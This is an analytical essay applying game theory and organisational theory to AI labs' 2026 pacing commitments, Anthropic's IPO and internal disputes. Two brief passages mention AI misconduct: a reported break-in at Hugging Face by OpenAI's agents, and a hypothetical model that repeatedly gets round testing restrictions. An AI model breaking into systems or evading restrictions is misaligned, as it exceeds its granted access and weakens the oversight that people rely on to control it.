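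*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for every lab to name publicly the person who can stop the training or release of a model, not just recommend stopping it. An analyst who doesn't know who has that power at a lab has little basis for modelling the lab as one player. Anthropic's own people disagree in public. The paper cites Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who stayed although he puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

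### Deals that have to pass at home

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a *two-level game*, in which a national leader bargains with foreign leaders while also needing the consent of people at home, such as members of parliament. He called the set of deals that people at home would accept the leader's *win-set*. Two leaders can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

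Suppose the chief executives of labs A and B both want to delay their next models by six months. Lab A's investors would tolerate up to five months, and its safety researchers would resign over anything shorter than two. Lab B's investors would tolerate up to three months, and its staff would accept anything. The labs can then agree only on a delay of two to three months. If lab A's investors lowered their limit to one month, lab A could not sign any deal, because no delay would satisfy both its investors and its researchers.

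A narrow win-set can help a negotiator, a point Putnam took from Schelling's work on bargaining. If lab B's chief executive wanted a short delay, the investors' limit would be a good reason to refuse anything over three months. The chief executive therefore has a reason to exaggerate how impatient the investors are, and lab A can't easily check.

Putnam also distinguished leaders who break a deal by choice from leaders whose own side won't let them keep it. Inspections and penalties can deter a lab from cheating deliberately, but they are much less effective when a chief executive signs in good faith and then loses the support of investors or staff.

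### What investors accepted in November 2026

Public investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they could refuse to buy the company's shares before it listed. *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (Reuters, 2026) reports that two weeks before the listing, potential investors were pressing for a lower valuation and knew the company needed capital. Buyers gain from a lower price, so they had a reason to sound reluctant whatever they thought. Reuters also linked their doubts partly to a sharp fall in technology shares, which had little to do with whether Anthropic would slow down.

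Anthropic then sold the shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026)). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Each dollar of the share price therefore brought in about $1 billion, and selling at $70 would have raised roughly $13 billion less. A chief executive considering whether to promise a costly slowdown that month would have had to weigh sums of that size.

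Investors accepted some delay. The prospectus told them that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, and that safety measures might slow it against competitors and reduce revenue growth (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026)). Their win-set therefore included a delay of about that length, but we can't tell from the sale whether it included a longer one. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to admit evaluators unilaterally but to slow down further only if the whole industry does.

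Staff also had a stake in the share price. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reported that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. An engineer with $10 million in shares could sell $1 million worth, and the other $9 million would still depend on the company's future.

Amodei announced Anthropic's further voluntary limits eleven days after trading began. The two-level game predicts this order, because investors who have paid can no longer refuse to buy. But Anthropic may not have had the measures ready earlier, and it had disclosed a training delay before the sale.

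### How a missing player changes the prediction

In the example built on Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, with a hazard of 8% a year, pacing was worth 10 to each lab and racing 7.7, so the two could restrain each other. That changes if a third lab is level with them and races whatever they do. Total harm from rivals' progress is assumed to stay the same, so each of a lab's two rivals does half of it. If the first two labs pace at half speed, each gains 0.15 a year from its own progress but loses 0.05 to the other pacing lab and 0.1 to the third. Its profits stop growing, and the 8% hazard continues because the third lab is past the safety threshold. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.15 + 0.08), or about 4.3, while racing is still worth 7.7, so both labs race.

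An analyst who left Chinese labs out of the game would therefore predict restraint, while one who included them would predict a race. By late July 2026, the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance, and anyone could download and modify it (Axios' *AI's manifesto war*).

The answer changes again if the third lab depends on the leaders. Axios reports that Amodei has called for tighter controls on chips and on *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the third lab could advance only by distilling the leaders' models, it would slow down when they did. If it also stayed below the threshold, pacing would again be worth 10. An analyst therefore needs to know how much of the third lab's progress depends on the leaders' models.

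Cloud companies can matter just as much. Suppose a lab pauses and gives up 20 units of computing power. If the cloud company sells them to a rival that already has 40, the rival now has 60 and may go faster because of the pause. If the first lab has to pay for the 20 units anyway, it can use them for safety research or customers' requests. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, and they see such commitments as a reason labs can't slow down. They're right about the cost, but the same contracts could keep a pausing lab's chips from going to its rivals.

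### Why the act can't supply its own explanation

Since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, economists have often inferred preferences from choices. The reasoning becomes circular when an analyst infers from Anthropic's call for a slowdown that the company values one, and then uses that value to explain the call.

To avoid this, the analyst can estimate the payoffs from one choice and use them to predict a different one. Even then, a choice reflects beliefs as well as values. A lab that gives up 2 units of payoff to make disaster less likely may value disaster at −100 and think it has cut the risk by two percentage points, or value it at −20 and think it has cut the risk by ten.

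The labs' call of 12 September 2026 is a good test because people have explained it in at least three ways. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each lab admit embedded evaluators, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

### Three sets of payoffs for one call

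Suppose two labs each earn 50 and can each spend 30 to race, that is, to develop faster. If only one races, it takes 40 of the other's earnings. If both race, neither takes any. The risk of disaster is 5% if neither races, 25% if one does and 40% if both do. *D* is the loss a lab assigns to a disaster.

| What happens | Payoff if *D* = 0 | Payoff if *D* = 60 | Payoff if *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
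| Both slow down | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| This lab slows down alone | 10 | −5 | −15 |
| This lab races alone | 60 | 45 | 35 |
| Both race | 20 | −4 | −20 |

When *D* is 0, the labs are a *cartel*, a group of rivals who agree to compete less so that all of them earn more. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each wants the agreement but is tempted to cheat. Neither will slow down alone, because its payoff would fall from 20 to 10. They also have to restrain small rivals, since if a newcomer used the slowdown to catch up and reduced each lab's payoff by more than 30, both labs would have done better to race.

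The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels break down when members can cheat in secret, so a cartel of AI labs would want to verify how fast each member is developing AI. The labs would have much less reason to let outsiders publish their findings about safety.

With *D* at 100, a lab slows down even if its rival races, because −15 is better than −20. It would accept evaluators who can embarrass it, and it would restrict rivals according to how dangerous their models are, whatever their size. But it slows down alone only because its fear is strong. If *D* is between 50 and about 67, a lab slows down only if its rival does, so a lab that won't slow down alone may still be sincerely afraid.

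In the third explanation, the labs gain from being seen to call for a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a slowdown could delay strict laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and give labs a respectable excuse if progress levelled off. A lab acting for show would make small, visible sacrifices, admit evaluators it could control, and say whatever its audience wanted to hear about small rivals.

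| Motive | Verification | Costs borne alone | Small rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of disaster | Accepts embarrassing findings | Large if fear is strong, otherwise small | Limits only the dangerous ones |
| Cartel | Wants to check rivals' speed | None | Limits any that could catch up |
| Display | Keeps control of the evaluators | Small and visible | Says what is popular |

### What the labs did next

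Anthropic gave METR internal access that led to published criticism of the company, which is evidence against both the cartel and display explanations. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up is weaker evidence because, although it alarmed people worried about safety, it was good news for potential buyers and came out two weeks before the share sale.

The writer Dave Karpf doubts that such arrangements verify anything. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that bank supervision works only because governments require it, and that evaluators on modest pay will end up applying for jobs at the lab they are checking. He also quotes another critic, who complains that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a bad report, it would look much more likely that the arrangement is for display.

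The labs' sacrifices fit moderate fear of disaster better than strong fear. No lab slowed down by much on its own in September, and Amodei presented coordinated pacing as something that would not give up commercial advantage. Anthropic had said earlier that a pause by one lab would only "change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Its later delay was a sacrifice that a member of a pure cartel would not make alone. But the delay also protected the company's models from theft, which a lab with no fear of disaster would want too.

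Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier (Lawfare). A lab afraid of disaster would take this position, but so could a cartel, which would give up little if the exemption ended as soon as a small company got close to the frontier. His support for chip controls also fits both motives, because the controls would hold back Chinese labs that are both potentially dangerous and serious competitors. Publishing safety methods for others to copy is better evidence of fear of disaster, because it makes it cheaper for small rivals to meet strict rules.

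Four subscribers to AI services made the cartel explanation a legal claim on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of what subscribers pay for. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

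Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Ordinary cartels avoid attention, so asking openly for a waiver counts against the cartel explanation, though a group wanting legal cover might do the same. The suit doesn't depend on motive, because even frightened companies could make an illegal agreement. It might still reveal motives if the court ordered the labs to hand over internal messages about what they expected to gain.

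A working cartel also has to reduce output. METR found rapid improvement at Anthropic in October, after the supposed agreement, so at least that lab had not slowed down much.

On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited its decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause (The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Mowshowitz finds support for part of this criticism in the prospectus, which presents AI that builds AI as essential to keeping up with rivals.

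The display explanation predicts this inconsistency. But a lab with *D* at 60 would also warn of disaster and race until its rivals stopped. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development, so their agreement that Anthropic is unsafe doesn't mean they agree about its motives.

A mixture of moderate fear and commercial interest fits the record better than a pure cartel or very strong fear, neither of which fits it well. Karpf similarly calls Amodei's concern genuine but secondary to his business, because "He is not worried enough to delay going public." However, a well-managed display of fear would have produced much the same record so far.

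### Costly signals and cheap talk

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal information that words can't. In his model, education costs able workers less than it costs other workers. Because of this difference, employers who can't observe ability can use education as a signal of it, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

Suppose each week of a pause lowers a careless lab's payoff by 3 but a careful lab's by only 1, because the careful lab values the safety work it can do in that time. If a reputation for care adds 12 to either lab's payoff, a careless lab will pause for up to four weeks to gain it and a careful lab for up to twelve, so a six-week pause shows that a lab is careful. If the reputation adds 30, a careless lab will pause for up to ten weeks, and a six-week pause no longer distinguishes the two. A delay is therefore weaker evidence of care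 just before a share sale, when a good reputation may be worth billions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a signal that doesn't require a lab to slow down. The lab would publish who made each important decision, how many decisions changed after someone objected, and whether anyone had ever used or tested its power to stop a model. A lab with good records could do this easily, but one that had ignored warnings would find it harder to imitate because the disclosures would expose its executives.

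A statement is *cheap talk* if making it does not itself change the speaker's payoff. Cheap talk can still inform listeners if the speaker has no reason to mislead them. In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out why this often fails in an assurance game. With *D* at 60 in the table above, a lab that plans to race gets 45 if its rival slows down and −4 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to slow down even though it will not do so itself. A lab would therefore call for a joint slowdown whether or not it planned to slow down, and a rival can learn nothing about its plans from the call.

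Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that speaking to two audiences at once can make talk more believable, because a lie that pleases one audience may hurt the speaker with the other. Regulators and investors both read a prospectus, and false statements in it can lead to lawsuits. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says this concern exists even within the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But companies also list remote dangers in prospectuses to protect themselves from later claims. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In September, by contrast, Amodei had told the public that Anthropic tried to put "prudence over profit".

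### When a payoff includes extinction or duty

Some people would assign extinction a payoff of minus infinity. Every plan with any risk of extinction then has an expected payoff of minus infinity, so a 5% risk ranks no better than a 40% risk, and a pause that leaves some danger ranks no better than any other risky plan.

A very large finite number causes a different problem. In the race above, a lab that slows down while its rival races loses 10. When *D* is one million, slowing down is still worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in 100,000. Nobody can measure the effect of one lab's decision that precisely, so the recommendation depends on a guess.

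The number also depends on whose losses count. Anthropic's shareholders could lose at most $1.5 trillion, the company's valuation in the sale. If each life is worth $1 million, the extinction of eight billion people would cost $8,000 trillion, more than 5,000 times as much. A founder who counts everyone's lives and an investor who counts only the shares could agree about the danger and still want opposite policies.

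Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of how likely investors think AI is to kill everyone. Someone choosing between Anthropic's shares and another company's can ignore extinction, because it would make both worthless. An investor who thinks extinction is quite likely might therefore still pay a high price for Anthropic's shares.

Payoffs don't always capture moral duties. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing something they know is worse for them. An analyst can represent a duty as a large reduction in the payoff for breaking it, but then a sufficiently large reward will always make the player break it. If the analyst instead removes the forbidden choice from the game, the player keeps the duty however large the reward.

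Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". If this promise is treated as a duty, Anthropic loses the option of continuing once it holds that belief. But Anthropic itself judges whether AI can be built safely, and higher rewards for continuing may make it less likely to conclude that it can't. Outsiders could test the promise only if the company said in advance what evidence would change its mind.

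## What do the models miss about conflict inside organisations?

An analyst who has picked the right players at a lab and knows what each wants still has to assume that their aims and options will stay the same until the dispute ends. Researchers who study organisations have doubted this assumption since the 1960s.

### Companies without settled goals

The political scientist James March argued in 1962 that a business firm is a political coalition. He developed the idea with the economist Richard Cyert in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, investors, managers and staff join a firm for different reasons and never fully reconcile them. They wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". In *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, the economist Gibbons (2019) counts this line among the founding ideas of research on how firms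 work internally.

A chief executive has to work as a broker in these conflicts, because paying everybody and announcing a common purpose won't end them. The executive wins support with what Cyert and March call side payments. Some are money, but many are promises about what the firm will do. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance, and this bargaining gives the school a new goal.

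In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control future AI systems. In a fixed game, the promise would be a move that served goals OpenAI already had. In Cyert and March's account, the promise helped to set those goals, because it gave safety researchers a claim they could use when competing with other teams for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

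Promises made to win people over can also change the total that a coalition has to divide, which the Shapley value treats as fixed. Suppose a lab would be worth 100 at full speed and 80 at a slower pace, and management can win over its researchers only by promising the slower pace. The coalition then has only 80 to divide. Gibbons points out that the Shapley value suits decisions that people can write into a contract, while firms exist largely to handle decisions that contracts don't cover.

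Cyert and March also noticed that firms often deal with incompatible goals one at a time. In 2026, OpenAI's executives put shipping dates ahead of a warning about monitoring, but that September they stopped training their strongest models for eleven days after a safety problem. In a model with fixed payoffs, the executives became more careful because they learned something new, so their caution should last. If Cyert and March are right, the safety problem temporarily took priority over commercial goals, and the caution should fade as the alarm does.

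Economists have since modelled parts of this account as games. Cyert and March expected staff to slant what they report and managers to allow for it, and later models of signalling and cheap talk describe both. Economists have done much less to model coalitions whose members compensate each other with policy concessions.

### Routines and rival officials

The political scientist Graham Allison objected to explaining a government's actions as the choices of one rational player. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), he offered two alternatives and applied them to the events of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island.

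According to the *organisational process* model, governments act through large organisations that follow rehearsed routines, which leaders can disturb but not really control. On 4 October, officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba. The flight that found the missiles took place ten days later, partly because the Air Force and the CIA were fighting over whose pilots should fly it. President Kennedy then wanted to consider a small air strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners had ruled this out because their files classed the missiles as mobile, although civilian experts later found that moving them took six days.

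Kennedy also ordered the Navy to move its blockade line closer to Cuba, to give the Soviet leaders more time to think. Allison calculated from the location of the first boarding that the Navy's destroyers had probably stayed on the original line, though he admitted that what happened was unclear.

In a typical game, a lab's decision to pause takes effect automatically. Gibbons makes the same complaint about most economic models of firms, in which the boss picks a decision "and then it just happens". At a real lab, somebody has to know which training runs are active, who can stop them and whether the order covers experiments that another team started. If managers failed to stop everything, a rival that saw computing work continue might wrongly conclude that the lab was cheating.

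Routines also help to explain why OpenAI was slow to detect its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. An analyst using a game-theoretic model would ask what executives gained by monitoring so little, while one following Allison would ask which alarms the company had installed and practised using. Both questions are useful, because executives also did not act on a warning when they were free to do so.

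Allison's other alternative, *bureaucratic politics*, treats a government's action as the result of bargaining among officials who each see a different side of the problem. They may end up with something none of them wanted. Their jobs shape their opinions, or as Allison puts it, "where you stand depends on where you sit". In a dispute over the B-36 bomber, for instance, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble and the head of the Air Force praised it.

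This model helps explain why the US government was defending its supply-chain label against Anthropic in court while White House officials discussed working with the company. A single player with consistent aims would need a subtle reason to do both, but officials with different jobs would not. People's positions don't always follow from their jobs, though. Ilya Sutskever changed sides during the November 2023 dispute without changing jobs.

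Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined what Allison's three models assume. They sorted models of policymaking by how many people decide, whether those people share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's two alternatives to the rational-player model could both fit the same category, in which several imperfectly rational people have conflicting goals and incomplete information. They found the rational-player model itself too simple because it left out each side's uncertainty about the other. The historian Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the 1999 edition of Allison's book still had some of its conceptual problems.

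Modellers can therefore capture much of bureaucratic politics by adding players to the game, as Putnam did with his two-level games. Routines are harder to include because the analyst would have to know which options an organisation can carry out, which ones its leaders wrongly think it can, and which ones its planners never mentioned to those leaders.

### Working out what the fight is about

In a game, the players know what they are choosing between. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick studied how people work that out. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) defines *sensemaking* as turning circumstances into a situation that people can put into words and act on. People often act first, then settle on a plausible story about what they have done and act on that story.

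*Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) cites Scott Snook's study of an accident over Iraq in April 1994, when two American fighter pilots shot down two friendly helicopters and killed 26 people. Snook asked how the pilots had come to see the helicopters as they did, because he had concluded that it was a mistake to ask why they had decided to fire. He realised that he might have made the same error as the pilots.

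Anthropic and the Pentagon seem to have disagreed about what their dispute was about. Amodei's objection was partly about Claude's reliability, while officials objected to a company controlling military operations. If that was their concern, neither proof that Claude was unreliable nor a more reliable Claude would have led them to accept Anthropic's veto. An analyst who gives each side a payoff for "keeping the restrictions" hides this difference and may waste time looking for a compromise on reliability.

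Weick also describes how people come to treat warnings as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that anomalies had become an accepted part of space shuttle flights before Challenger exploded in 1986. Similarly, a lab may spend a week investigating the first time a model gets round a restriction in testing, but by the tenth time staff may record it as a known behaviour. Nine harmless incidents can be a good reason to worry less, so an analyst would need to know whether anyone at the lab had weighed them as evidence or whether people had stopped noticing.

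Sensemaking is hard to refute because someone can always tell a story about how people came to see things as they did. Records from the time help to test such stories. If people described a dispute in private messages at the time as a fight about honesty, but testified three years later that it was about safety, they probably settled on the safety explanation afterwards.

### Too many equilibria

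Suppose two teams at a lab share computing power and play a prisoner's dilemma every month. Each team can cooperate by giving up chips it doesn't need, or defect by hoarding them. Each team gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. After each month, there is a 90% chance that they will play again, so the game lasts ten months on average.

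If the two teams play only once, both hoard. In repeated play, each team could share until the other hoards and then hoard forever. Sharing then earns each team 3 a month for an expected ten months, or 30. A team that hoards from the start gets 4 in the first month and 2 a month for an expected nine more, or 22. Sharing is therefore an equilibrium. Constant hoarding is also an equilibrium, but it earns each team only 20.

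Some equilibria also favour one team. Suppose both teams share for three months, and in every fourth month the second team hoards while the first still shares. The first team averages 2.25 a month and the second 3.25. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent hoarding, the first team does better by accepting it. The first team is most tempted to hoard in the month before the second team does, when keeping to the pattern is worth about 22.1 and hoarding 22.

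The *folk theorem* is roughly the result that, if the players in a repeated game care enough about the future, almost any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Lasting peace between a lab's teams, lasting conflict and mild exploitation of one team by another could therefore all fit the same model. An analyst who says that the teams cooperate "because the game is repeated" still has to explain why they reached that equilibrium rather than another.

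### Moves that nobody had listed

In the two-month testing dispute, when a rival has offered the staff jobs, management delays the release because the staff would otherwise quit. Suppose that on the second day an engineer suggests releasing the AI model to 50 trusted customers, which would be worth 3 to management and 1 to staff. Staff would stay, because quitting would be worth 0 to them, and management would choose the limited release over a delay worth 2. A game-theoretic model drawn up on the first day would have wrongly predicted a delay, even with every payoff correct, because it would not have included the limited release as an option.

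An analyst can only include moves that someone has thought of. The limited release was missing on the first day because nobody had thought of it, and OpenAI's directors seem not to have planned for Microsoft's offer to hire their whole staff. The same problem arises when a new player, such as a court or a union, enters halfway through. If the analyst adds these moves and players afterwards, the model fits because it was changed to match what happened, so the fit is poor evidence that the model is right.

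In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), the political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro argued that researchers who explained politics as rational choice often ignored awkward facts or got round them with "post hoc alterations to deductive arguments". Johnson (1996) quotes this charge and grants that it contains a kernel of truth. Green and Shapiro also objected to models with so many unobservable quantities that nothing could refute them, and found that the successful predictions were often banal.

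Defenders of the theory replied in a 1995 journal issue devoted to the book. Some said that Green and Shapiro should have compared the theory with a real competitor instead of an ideal. Others valued it as a source of surprising ideas, a benefit that statistical tests would not measure. Some also said that hardly anyone in political science could meet the book's standards.

The demand for a real competitor is fair, and it should apply to games about AI companies too. An analyst could compare a game of the Pentagon dispute with an account in Allison's style and see which explains more of the same emails and dates. The other two replies don't help a model if its author chose the payoffs after learning the result.

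### Can a game explain a single event?

Most of the work that Green and Shapiro criticised dealt with recurring events, such as elections. In *Analytic Narratives* (1998), Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast used rational choice to explain particular historical episodes. In *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (2000), Bates, Greif and colleagues recall that many scholars had thought such big events outside the theory's scope. Boardroom fights at AI labs are also single events, so the same question arises of whether rational choice can explain them.

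Greif's chapter is about medieval Genoa, where powerful clans lived in peace under elected consuls until 1164 and then fought a civil war until 1194. Mongin (2018) explains Greif's model in *Analytic Narratives*, a survey of the method. Each clan divides its money between trade and deterring the others from seizing the city. When the German emperor threatens Genoa, control of the city is worth less, because whoever holds it must bear the burden of fighting him. The clans can then spend less on deterrence and more on trade. Greif attributes the move from peace to war to changes in this threat.

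Peace returned to Genoa after 1194 under a *podestà*, a magistrate from outside the city. In Greif's model, the podestà helps a clan that resists an attack but sides with the attacker if the clan doesn't resist. Each clan therefore has a reason to fight back, which discourages attacks. Historians can check the records to see whether the podestà was as strong and as well paid as the model requires. Critics objected that the German emperor, not the Genoese, had created the office.

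Jon Elster, who had himself written influential work on rational choice, accused the book *Analytic Narratives* of "excessive ambition" in *Rational Choice History* (2000). He objected that it treated large groups as if they had a single mind, neglected emotions and other motives that don't involve calculation, and offered too little evidence of what people had believed and wanted. Without that evidence, a model that matches events may be only a plausible story.

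Bates and colleagues answered that they did not need a full psychology of everyone involved. They moved back and forth between the model and the evidence, changing the model when it implied something false about the case. This is a reasonable way to develop an explanation, but it also fits the model to facts they already know. Testing the model requires evidence they had not looked at when they last changed it.

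Mongin takes a position between the two sides. The studies do not strictly deduce events from a theory, although some of their supporters would like them to, and part of the explanation has to come from the historical narrative. Rosenthal, for example, begins his chapter by asking why political institutions changed faster in England than in absolutist France. His model correctly implies that England had higher taxes, but Mongin finds it unclear how the model answers that question.

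Elster's complaint about evidence is easier to meet for AI companies than for Genoa, because lawsuits have already made private messages from the OpenAI and Pentagon disputes public. His complaint about emotion still applies, since someone who feels betrayed may turn down a settlement that is better by every measure in the analyst's table.

### When the players see different games

In 1977, the British researcher Peter Bennett proposed *hypergames*, in which each player has its own version of the game and may not know that the others have different ones. Bennett and Malcolm Dando used the idea to study the fall of France in 1940, when French commanders gave too little thought to a German attack through the Ardennes forest.

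Suppose the staff in the testing dispute are worried about safety, but management believes they are really angry about pay. Management plans to release the model and offer a bonus that costs it 1. It expects the bonus to raise the staff's payoff for staying from −1 to 0.5. That would beat the rival's offer, worth 0, so staff would stay and management would get 4. But the staff consider the bonus a bribe worth nothing to them, so they quit and management gets −5.

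An ordinary game with incomplete information can describe some of these mistakes. If management thought there was a probability *q* that staff would refuse the bonus, releasing the model would be worth 4 − 9*q*, so it should delay if *q* was above 22%. In the hypergame, the possibility of a dispute about safety has not occurred to management, so it doesn't estimate *q* and takes no precautions. If it saw even a 10% risk, it would probably take some, such as asking a few engineers what they thought.

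Hypergames suit conflicts in which people disagree about what the fight is about, and they fit Weick's account better than a standard game does. But they give the analyst more freedom to explain events afterwards, since almost any blunder makes sense in some imagined game, so the analyst needs evidence from before the blunder of what each side thought the options were.

### Rankings without numbers

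Marc Kilgour, Keith Hipel and Liping Fang introduced the *graph model for conflict resolution* in 1987. The analyst lists the possible states of a dispute, marks which player can move it from one state to another, and ranks the states by each player's preferences. The ranking needs no numbers, which is useful because an analyst can often easily defend the claim that staff would rather have more testing than a bonus, but not the claim that they value the testing at 2 and the bonus at 1.5.

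A state is stable for a player who has no reason to leave it, which depends on how far ahead the player looks. If two labs in a prisoner's dilemma are both holding back, a lab that looks one move ahead will race, because it most prefers racing alone. A lab that looks two moves ahead sees that its rival would then race too, since the rival prefers a joint race to being left behind. Both labs like a joint race less than joint restraint, so restraint is stable for labs that look two moves ahead.

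This method shows how a threat can work without requiring the analyst to invent payoffs. It also suits disputes in which some moves are irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, because the analyst can draw an arrow in one direction only. But a joint race is also stable in the same example, so the problem of multiple equilibria remains. The analyst must also decide how far ahead each lab looks, and can choose whichever answer fits the case.

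The basic graph model uses only rankings, which can't determine how much risk a player should take, so it could not produce the 30% threshold for delaying the release in the testing dispute.

### Promises that no court would enforce

Gibbons and the economist Rebecca Henderson argued in 2012 that similar firms perform differently partly because of *relational contracts*, which are understandings that no court could enforce but that people keep because they value their future dealings. A worker on Toyota's assembly line, for instance, can pull a cord to stop production. A competitor could copy the cord in a day, but its workers would still have to learn when to pull it and to trust managers not to punish them for it.

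Gibbons and Henderson name two obstacles, credibility and clarity. Suppose a lab's managers promise two extra months of testing whenever staff raise a serious alarm. Breaking the promise would gain the managers 3, but staff would then stop making an extra effort worth 1 to the managers in each later quarter. If the relationship has an 80% chance of surviving each quarter, the expected value of that future effort is 4, more than the 3 gained by breaking the promise, so the managers keep it.

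If there is also a 10% chance each quarter of an honest misunderstanding about what counts as a serious alarm, and staff take it for a betrayal, the future effort is worth only about 2.6 and management does better by breaking its promise. Nobody's aims have changed, but the promise is no longer credible because it is vague. OpenAI's promise of computing power had a similar weakness. The company was to provide it over four years, which left room to argue about how much the team could demand in any one year.

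This repair deals well with promises that change a firm's direction, which Cyert and March thought very important. But it is still a repeated game, so it has many equilibria. Gibbons mentions newer models in which relationships are hard to build and hard to change, so a firm's early history affects its later performance. Two labs with the same staff, money and written rules could then respond differently to the same safety alarm because they had handled their first alarms differently.

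### Two firms with different languages

Colleagues can also come into conflict when they share a goal. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, studied this with laboratory firms made up of a manager and an employee, who both looked at the same 16 pictures of offices. The manager had to describe eight of them in a set order so that the employee could pick them out. The faster they finished, the more they earned.

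Over 20 rounds, the pairs developed a private shorthand in which a word or two could replace a long description of who was sitting where. Weber and Camerer treated this shorthand as a simple form of organisational culture. They then merged the firms, so that a manager also had to direct an employee who had learned a different shorthand.

Performance fell after the merger. Participants had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they blamed the people from the other firm more than the clash between the two firms' conventions. An analyst who listened only to their complaints might have modelled the two groups as having opposed payoffs, although they would all have earned more if they had all worked faster.

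The same mistake is possible at an AI lab. Safety staff and product staff may mean different things by "ready for release", and each may think the other is reckless or obstructive. A lab could test this by asking the two teams to judge separately whether 20 old models were ready for release. If they disagreed about models that no longer mattered commercially, the cause would more likely be different standards than different interests.

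The experiment isolates conventions by leaving out most of what makes mergers hard. Each firm had two people and a culture less than a day old, and nobody stood to gain if the merger failed. A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic, which OpenAI's directors briefly discussed in November 2023, would have combined hundreds of people, many of whom might have opposed it from the start. The results show that a shared goal would not have prevented a loss in that merger, but not how large the loss would have been.

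### Should anyone use games to forecast?

The economist Ariel Rubinstein, who built one of the standard models of bargaining, thinks it is a mistake to expect any forecasts from game theory. He compares its models to fables. The fable of the fox and the grapes can help people notice how they talk themselves out of wanting things, but it is not a way to predict a particular fox's behaviour. Similarly, a manager can learn from the testing dispute to ask where the staff could go if they quit, even if no real dispute has those payoffs.

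Treating the models as fables avoids most of the objections above, because a fable can have invented numbers and several possible endings, and events can't refute it. But it also rules out using the models to make forecasts, which is much of what people want from them. For example, a legislature considering a larger fine for AI labs needs to know whether the fine would make labs break the rules less often.

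Game theory has also produced accurate forecasts in some settings. Economists have used it since the 1990s to design government auctions of radio spectrum, and the results of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's bargaining experiment fit one theory's numerical predictions better than another's. In both cases the rules were fixed, everyone knew who the players were, and the payoffs were mostly money. Disputes inside AI labs often meet none of these conditions.

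The forecasting researcher Kesten Green published a more direct test in 2002. He gave descriptions of six real conflicts to 21 game theorists and asked them to predict what the parties had decided. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for people using unaided judgement. When other participants acted out the conflicts in assigned roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time.

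Six conflicts are a small sample, and the game theorists worked from short descriptions, without the months of research that a serious model needs. The results are still evidence against both dismissing game theory and relying on it alone. The game theorists forecast somewhat better than people using untrained judgement, so their skill may have helped. But people who had to argue, misunderstand each other and improvise came much closer to what happened.

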